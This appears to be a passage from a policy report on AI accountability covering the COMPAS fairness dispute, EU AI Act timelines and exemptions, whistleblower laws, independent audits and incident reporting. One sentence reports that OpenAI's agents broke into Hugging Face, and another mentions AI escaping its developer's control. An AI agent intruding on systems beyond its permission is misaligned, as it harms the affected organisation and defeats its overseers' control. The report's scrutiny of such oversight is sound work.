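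The recorded reoffending rates in Broward County were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable once PPV was roughly equal. Both sides reported true numbers from the same file but disagreed about which number should measure fairness. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

Her formula does not make the imbalance harmless. If a court jailed everyone with a higher-risk rating and released everyone else, a Black defendant who would not have reoffended would be almost twice as likely to go to jail as a white defendant who would not have reoffended. ProPublica made much the same point in its reply to the company, quoting the view that a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

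ProPublica also found that, after allowing for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. This is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the COMPAS survey has more than 130 questions, and answers that the reporters didn't have could explain some of the gap.

### A mistake in the file

Three years later, the economist Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that some of ProPublica's numbers, though accurate for its data file, were wrong for the defendants. The file included people scored after 1 April 2014, less than two years before the reporters stopped collecting records. ProPublica correctly dropped those who had not reoffended, because it could not follow them for the full two years. But it kept those who had already reoffended, which wrongly added 998 reoffenders.

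| | Black defendants, ProPublica's file | Black defendants, corrected | White defendants, ProPublica's file | White defendants, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years (p) | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Did not reoffend but rated higher risk (FPR) | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| Reoffended but rated low risk (FNR) | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Rated higher risk and reoffended (PPV) | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

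The correction left ProPublica's main finding intact, because the false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend. It weakened the vendor's case more, because a higher-risk rating turned out to be right about half the time, not about 60%, and the gap between the groups widened from four points to six. The vendor had used ProPublica's file in its reply without noticing the error, as had many researchers. By 2019 the file was perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness.

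Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data. Outsiders cannot check anonymous testimony or an unpublished leak in this way, so similar mistakes in those sources may go unnoticed.

Other parts of the dispute remain open. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* reports an attempt to infer parts of the secret COMPAS formula from public data. The results contradicted some of ProPublica's claims about the formula and suggested that COMPAS scores may often be miscalculated.

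In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) question the reoffending rates in the same 2013–14 data. The file records arrests, and there is no reliable data on who commits crimes. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, p is too high for that group, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups may still exaggerate Black defendants' risk of crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that models such as COMPAS amplify the bias in the arrest data. Their point about arrests is strong, but nobody can measure how far p is wrong by reanalysing a file that contains only arrests.

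### How much does journalism change?

ProPublica's analysis was very influential. Birhane and colleagues reviewed AI audits by academics, journalists, civil society groups, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies, and concluded that those by journalists had the greatest impact. Examples of that impact include the US Justice Department's settlement with Facebook, which required the company to stop using a targeting tool for housing advertisements, and the abolition of an algorithm that had favoured rich, urban patients when allocating liver transplants.

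Birhane and colleagues sampled journalism from two American outlets, ProPublica and The Markup, which they chose because both were prominent and had done extensive audits. This excluded small local newsrooms whose investigations changed nothing. The researchers also looked for impact in auditors' own reports and in related news stories, where journalists' successes are easy to find. They acknowledge that the impact of academic work is often unclear when it is published. Their ranking is plausible for the best investigations, but it is weak evidence about journalism in general and does not measure accuracy.

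Richards and colleagues suggest that ordinary coverage achieves less. Editors of the AI Incident Database began marking responses to incidents in 2023 and had marked any for only 48 of the 962 incidents. Most of these responses came from victims, politicians or others who had not built or used the system. Only five reports were official statements that a developer or user of the system had volunteered. The editors may have missed some, but companies evidently often leave press reports about their AI without a formal answer.

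Allmendinger and colleagues found little effect on securities filings either. Companies changed their filings to refer specifically to an incident's technology or harm after only 23 of the 1,901 incidents. Some companies changed their products, but usually under pressure from regulators and courts as well as the press. Cruise, a self-driving car company, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

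### What audits can do that leaks cannot

An auditor with access to an organisation's records can draw a random sample and estimate a rate. ProPublica did this to check its own work. It examined 400 randomly chosen cases and found that 3.75% had errors in matching scores to criminal records, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points either way. Nobody could calculate such a margin for 400 cases picked by a leaker without knowing why the leaker had picked them. The Swedish welfare agency's random checks were valuable because they, too, could be used to estimate a rate.

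Auditors can also repeat their measurements. GAO's second look at face recognition, in 2023, showed which agencies had discovered unauthorised accounts since its first survey. NIST's face recognition tests use common sets of photographs, so outsiders can compare the results over time. Reporters rarely get a second leak from the same place, partly because organisations tighten security after the first.

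Some auditors, including regulators, also have the legal power to demand answers. Sweden's inspectorate had obtained data that the welfare agency refused to give reporters. But this power does not guarantee a quick or complete answer, as British Columbia's privacy commissioner has found with OpenAI.

A formal investigation does not guarantee that the public will see its findings. Designers of AI incident databases took aviation as their model, and it has some of the world's most developed rules for investigating accidents. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a paper, presented to the UN's aviation agency, that found only 57% of the 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report.

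## Would current laws and proposed reforms have caught these cases?

Auditors with legal powers can obtain records that reporters cannot, and lawmakers have recently added to those powers. The broadest new law is the European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. California has passed a narrower law on the most advanced AI models, and researchers have proposed independent audits of the companies that build them. These measures would have helped in some cases, but exemptions, late start dates and narrow definitions exclude many of the uses that leaks exposed.

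### When the EU's rules start

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many that police, border guards, employers and welfare offices use. Providers, the organisations that develop a system, must test it, document it and look for bias. Deployers, the organisations that use it, also have duties, and public bodies must write an impact assessment.

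The bans have applied since February 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. One ban covers building a face recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet, as Clearview did. It gives European regulators another ground to act against the company, but it would not have revealed which American officers were running searches.

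The high-risk duties were also due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them a few days beforehand. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing, migration and welfare, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) listed only five of the 27 countries as having notified the Commission of their main contact authority, and three more whose choice was provisional.

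Systems already in use get even longer to comply. The high-risk duties don't apply to them until someone significantly changes their design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A city that starts scoring welfare recipients in November 2027 could therefore have nearly three years to comply, while one that starts in January 2028 would have to comply immediately. Rotterdam changed its model's variables four times, and regulators might treat changes like that as significant enough to end the grace period.

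Sweden's Social Insurance Agency said that in 2025 it stopped using its machine learning profile so that it could assess whether the profile complied with the AI Act. So the act may have had an effect before its high-risk duties applied. Under the new dates, the agency could have kept using the profile unchanged until 2030 without breaching those duties, though data protection law would still have applied.

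### Military and national security uses

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (*Article 2*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide). Lavender would be exempt even if Israel were an EU member. Lawmakers reasoned that public international law, which governs defence, was a more appropriate framework (*Recital 24*, in the same guide). But under that framework, states review their own weapons and need not publish the reviews.

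The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an intelligence service and a police force share a face recognition system, the police's use of it should still fall under the act. The boundary may be hard to draw because national security and ordinary public security overlap, according to an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog. A government that wanted to keep a system like Mobile Fortify out of the act could argue that finding people to deport protects national security. A court might reject the argument, but someone would first have to learn of the system and sue.

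Police forces also lobbied for special treatment. *Automating Authority*, a report by Statewatch, which monitors European policing, quotes a document crediting an informal group of senior officers with "important changes" in the governments' negotiating position. The changes included exceptions to a duty to publish which AI systems police use.

### A register with a closed section

Providers and public-sector deployers must register high-risk systems in an EU database. Police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a "secure non-public section" that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. Lawmakers did not postpone this duty, but they did postpone the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so organisations probably have little to register before December 2027.

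Entries in the closed section are also shorter. Statewatch's *Annex II* marks the fields that do not apply to police and migration systems, including the description of the data a system uses and how it works, and the deployer's summary of its impact assessment.

If a European border agency had launched an app like Mobile Fortify under these rules, officials at a regulator could have looked it up, but a newspaper could not have. Even the officials could not have found out from the entry how many photographs the app searched, which Americans learned from a leaked manual. The US inventory listed the app eight months late, but anyone could read the entry.

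Providers can also avoid most of the duties by deciding that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. The Commission proposed dropping the requirement to register such systems. Lawmakers kept it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), but simplified the entry and removed the short summary of the provider's reasons. A regulator can still ask for the full assessment. DHS made a similar decision about ELITE, its address-finding tool, but published its reasoning, so critics could dispute it.

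### Impact assessments under the act

The European Commission's *Article 27* sets out what the EU AI Act requires of a public body before it first uses a high-risk system. The body must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what the body will do if the harm occurs. It then sends the results to the national authority that enforces the act.

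ICE would have had to finish such an assessment before giving its officers Mobile Fortify. It would also have had to notify an outside regulator, whereas the 2025 White House memo allowed the reviewer to come from the same agency. The public would still have seen none of it, because police agencies that use AI do not have to put a summary in the register.

Rotterdam's officials would have had to identify the groups at risk, as the city's own Court of Audit did in 2021. But the assessment does not have to include error rates for each group, which the reporters measured. The Swedish agency could have cited its own lenient fairness test. Providers' separate duty to look for bias might have caught more in both cases, since each body had developed or commissioned its own model.

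Two of the 2026 changes could make bias easier to find. Organisations may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to detect bias, even in systems that are not high-risk. Bodies that enforce equality law, unlike reporters, also have the right to obtain documents about a system through the regulator, which must ask the provider or deployer for them if necessary. The article *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the act sets only a minimum for these assessments, so countries could demand more rigorous ones.

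### Public registers in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain and the Netherlands already have public registers, and both have large gaps. UK government departments are supposed to publish an algorithmic transparency record for each significant tool, describing what it does and who is responsible for it. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found in March 2025 that the UK register had only 33 records that January. Police forces do not have to publish records, and very few have.

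The Dutch government opened its national algorithm register in December 2022. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that central government bodies had disclosed 433 AI systems to it, of which only 5% were in the register. The true share could be lower if the bodies had forgotten some systems or did not know about them. The bodies had no legal duty to register their systems at the time of the audit.

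Both counts are now old, and the registers may have improved. Even a complete Dutch register would have come too late for Rotterdam, which paused its model in 2021. Residents would also have learned less from it than they did from the reporters. An entry can show that a city scores people on welfare and list the data it uses, but it does not include the model. It might, however, prompt someone to request the model.

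No register would have revealed that officers were trying Clearview for free, because their headquarters did not know about the software and so could not register it.

### What the EU can demand from chatbot companies

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers over chatbot companies than any of the bodies that investigated the earlier cases. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, examine the models and order changes. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

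The 2026 amendments also made the office the sole supervisor of most chatbots that companies build on their own models, such as Meta AI and ChatGPT. Its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. A company that gives false or misleading answers risks a fine. GAO could not fine federal agencies that wrongly denied using Clearview.

These powers would have let the office obtain Meta's internal standards for its chatbots. To punish Meta, however, officials would also have needed a rule that the standards broke, and the act does not generally class ordinary chatbots as high-risk. It does ban AI that exploits people's age to distort their behaviour in a seriously harmful way, but lawyers could dispute whether flirting with a 13-year-old meets that test. A further ban, which the 2026 amendments set to start on 2 December 2026, covers systems that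 generate child sexual abuse material but does not clearly extend to romantic conversations in text.

The OpenAI case would have been even harder to catch. The act has no rule on when a company should report a user to the police, so the office would have had little reason to examine OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

### Whom an insider can tell

Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. In a guide written before that date, Koivula and Koch, who work on AI policy and whistleblowing, explain that the directive protects employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff. An employer accused of retaliation has to prove that the punishment had nothing to do with the report.

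Insiders can report inside the organisation or go straight to a public authority. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to the companies it supervises (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). It has promised to tell them how it is following up within three months, or six in exceptional cases (eucrim, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

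The directive protects people who go to a reporter only in certain circumstances, such as when nobody has acted properly on their earlier report, the public is in imminent danger, reprisal is likely, or the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer. National laws differ, and many treat the press as a last resort.

Even before 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive covered consumer protection and privacy. A Meta employee with an EU contract could probably have reported the company's chatbot standards to a consumer authority, which would have had three months to respond. Meta removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, so going to the press may well have been quicker.

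The EU whistleblower directive would probably have protected a Microsoft employee in the Netherlands who told the Dutch privacy regulator that the company was storing Palestinians' phone calls there. But the directive excludes national security matters, especially defence procurement, and Microsoft might have argued that the exclusion covered its contract with Israel's defence ministry. The directive would not have protected the officers who described Lavender, because they served outside the EU and were reporting on a war.

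California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, protects fewer disclosures. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two levels of protection, both only for employees whose contracts come under California law. Any employee of a company that develops the most advanced models is protected when reporting a breach of SB 53, but only those responsible for handling critical safety incidents are protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that does not involve a breach.

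A catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government (Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107*).

SB 53 was not yet in force when OpenAI staff argued over the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025, and it would not have helped them even if it had been. The attack killed eight people, but failing to call the police did not break the law. The text on FindLaw lists the state's attorney general, a US federal authority and certain colleagues as the recipients staff could have gone to. The list does not include reporters or the Canadian police, whom some of the staff wanted to alert.

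Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises these definitions as too narrow. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* is more positive, calling the rights unprecedented and suggesting that a good lawyer could extend them to some contractors. California also has a general law that protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to public agencies, but it might not have covered Meta's rules or OpenAI's decision, because insiders would have had to believe that the company was breaking a law.

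The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill, would let insiders nationwide take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their managers. Workers who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026). Its sponsor, Chuck Grassley, argues that companies' confidentiality agreements deter people from speaking up (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The bill was introduced in May 2025 and was still in committee in June 2026.

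Adding Congress to the list would matter, because its members wrote publicly to Meta and DHS about the leaks. The bill still leaves out the press, though its supporters can reasonably argue that officials are better placed than a newspaper to keep trade secrets and personal data confidential.

Older protections can cover federal employees who disclose information to the press. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights. If the person who leaked the Mobile Fortify emails worked for ICE, they might be able to claim the same protection. They would have to have reasonably believed that the emails showed lawbreaking, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or a danger to the public.

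### Independent audits of AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine the companies that build the most advanced AI, with access to non-public information. The auditors would test models, read governance records and interview staff. They would check each company's safety claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

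The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much an audit can establish. At the first, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best that current audits achieve, and recommend it as the starting point for advanced AI generally. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more internal information, rely less on the company's claims and examine risks across the organisation. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

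A second-level audit would have had a good chance of finding Meta's chatbot standards, because auditors would have read the company's rules. They could have challenged those rules if they had compared them with other companies' rules or the advice of child-protection experts, instead of judging Meta only by its own policy.

OpenAI's police referrals would also have been in scope, because the proposal covers how companies make safety decisions. But an audit that samples decisions can easily miss a rare mistake. Suppose one in 1,000 banned accounts should have been referred to the police but was not. An auditor who examined 300 at random would have only a 26% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰). If the rate were one in 20, the auditor would almost certainly find several.

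Cost is a fair objection, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some costs will always remain and will rise with the level of assurance. The sampling need not be expensive for a large company. If three experts each spent an hour on each of 300 accounts, that would take 900 hours, or about half a year for one person. Continuous monitoring of a whole company would cost far more, and there are too few qualified auditors now.

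Companies also worry that auditors could leak valuable or dangerous information. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. They suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive files on the company's premises, or using AI to summarise material that outsiders should not see. This is a reasonable answer for documents, but an AI summary is a weaker check if the company controls the AI that writes it.

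Customers' privacy is harder to protect. An auditor of OpenAI's referrals would have to read people's private conversations. OpenAI's staff already read the flagged ones, so a few auditors bound by confidentiality would intrude only a little more, and the company could remove names first. An independent auditor at Microsoft would have faced the same limit as Covington, which could search business records but not open the Israeli military's files.

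Auditors who depend on a company's fees may also become reluctant to criticise it. The proposal would make auditors disclose financial ties, standardise their terms so that companies cannot shop for a friendly firm, and require a gap before people move between auditing and industry. It does not settle who should pay. The EU's 2026 amendments partly answer this by letting the AI Office appoint outside auditors itself and recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules. The company would then not choose its examiner, though a regulator could have its own reasons to be lenient with a large company.

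Brundage and colleagues' proposal covers only developers of advanced AI, so it excludes Clearview, Hikvision and the agencies that use face recognition. Similar access would have helped in those cases too. For example, an auditor with Clearview's search logs could have found the trial users GAO missed.

### Protected access for reporters and researchers

Reporters who test a product may break its terms of use. The Wall Street Journal's testers, for example, posed as children to examine Meta's chatbots. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy. "Red teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Under the proposal, AI companies would promise not to sue or ban testers who act in good faith, protect users' privacy and follow rules for reporting what they find.

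A company might worry that criminals would describe their attacks as research. Independent reviewers could decide who qualifies, since a company that did the vetting itself could exclude its critics. A promise of this kind also would not protect anyone who stole data or harmed users.

Legal protection for testers would have helped the newspaper's reporters find what Meta's chatbots did, but not find the standards that allowed it. It would have done little in Sweden, where the welfare agency refused to give reporters data. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to solving that problem, because it lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms. But applicants must belong to a research organisation, which most newsrooms are not, and the law does not cover welfare offices.

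Privacy is the main objection to giving reporters data about welfare recipients, and Rotterdam's accidental release of individual records shows why. A city could let reporters run tests on its computers and take away only the results. The rescoring tests in Rotterdam required the model and the data, but the findings could be reported without showing readers any individual's record. The city would still have to agree to this, or a law would have to compel it.

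### Mandatory incident reports

Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the risk is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The office will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. The reports themselves are exempt from public records requests, according to the bill's text on Sidley's website.

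The Tumbler Ridge case would not qualify as a critical safety incident, because the definition centres on stolen models, catastrophic risks and AI that escapes its developer's control. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not qualify either.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include breaches of fundamental rights. That definition might have covered the case of the woman in Oregon whom Mobile Fortify misidentified twice, if officers had treated the two wrong names as a fault worth reporting. But the duty to report mainly concerns high-risk systems, and the Commission had not finished its guidance on it by the summer of 2026.

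Confidential incident reporting makes companies more willing to admit mistakes, and a regulator who sees many reports may notice a pattern that no single company could. But these reports are a poor way to find deliberate policies. Meta's lawyers had approved its chatbot standards, and ICE intended its officers to scan people who could not refuse, so neither had a malfunction to report.

### The measures compared

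The table treats each measure as if it had been fully in force where the case happened, with its current exemptions. "Independent audits" means audits with the kind of inside access that Brundage and colleagues propose, but applied to any organisation.

| Case | Registers and impact assessments | Whistleblower laws | Independent audits | Protected outside access | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
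| Clearview's trial users | No: headquarters did not know | Partly: staff could tell a privacy regulator | Yes: the logs listed the searches | No: tests do not reveal customers | No: a search is not an incident |
| Mobile Fortify | Partly: regulators would know, but not the public | Partly: federal staff have some protection | Yes: records showed unfinished checks | No: outsiders cannot use the app | Partly: the Oregon error might count |
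| Xinjiang and Iran | No: the state controls the records | No: the state punishes sources | No: the state refuses entry | No: the state refuses access | No: the state would receive the report |
| Lavender | No: military exemption | No: military secrecy | No: outsiders have no right of entry | No: the data is classified | No: military exemption |
| Hikvision's review | No: the review itself needs no entry | No: it revealed no clear breach of these laws | Partly: the auditor would publish its own conclusion, if admitted | No: the contracts were internal | No: a contract is not an incident |
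| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | No: storing calls is not a listed AI use | Partly: Dutch staff could tell a privacy regulator | Partly: business records only | No: the data was private | No: nothing had malfunctioned |
| Rotterdam and Sweden | Partly: risks listed, but not measured | Partly: staff could report unlawful bias | Yes: the files allowed tests | Yes: reporters needed the data | No: the harm built up slowly |
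| Meta's chatbot rules | No: not a high-risk system | Partly: EU staff could tell a consumer authority | Yes: auditors would read the rules | Partly: tests find replies, not rules | No: the rules allowed it |
| OpenAI's referral decision | No: not a registered use | No: below California's threshold | Partly: a sample could miss the account | No: the chats were private | No: outside the definition |

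Independent audits do best of these measures but have the least legal backing. The AI Office can send auditors only to the companies and systems it supervises. Imposing Brundage and colleagues' wider proposal on an unwilling company would require new laws or pressure from customers, insurers and investors.

None of these measures works against a government that refuses outside scrutiny. China and Iran can ignore a foreign register or refuse entry to an auditor, as both have refused UN investigators, and Israel's military decides what outsiders may see of Lavender. Foreign laws can still restrict the companies that supply such governments, if those companies do business abroad. The EU's directive does not protect an insider in Xinjiang or Tehran unless their work comes under EU law, and neither the directive nor SB 53 includes a right to asylum.
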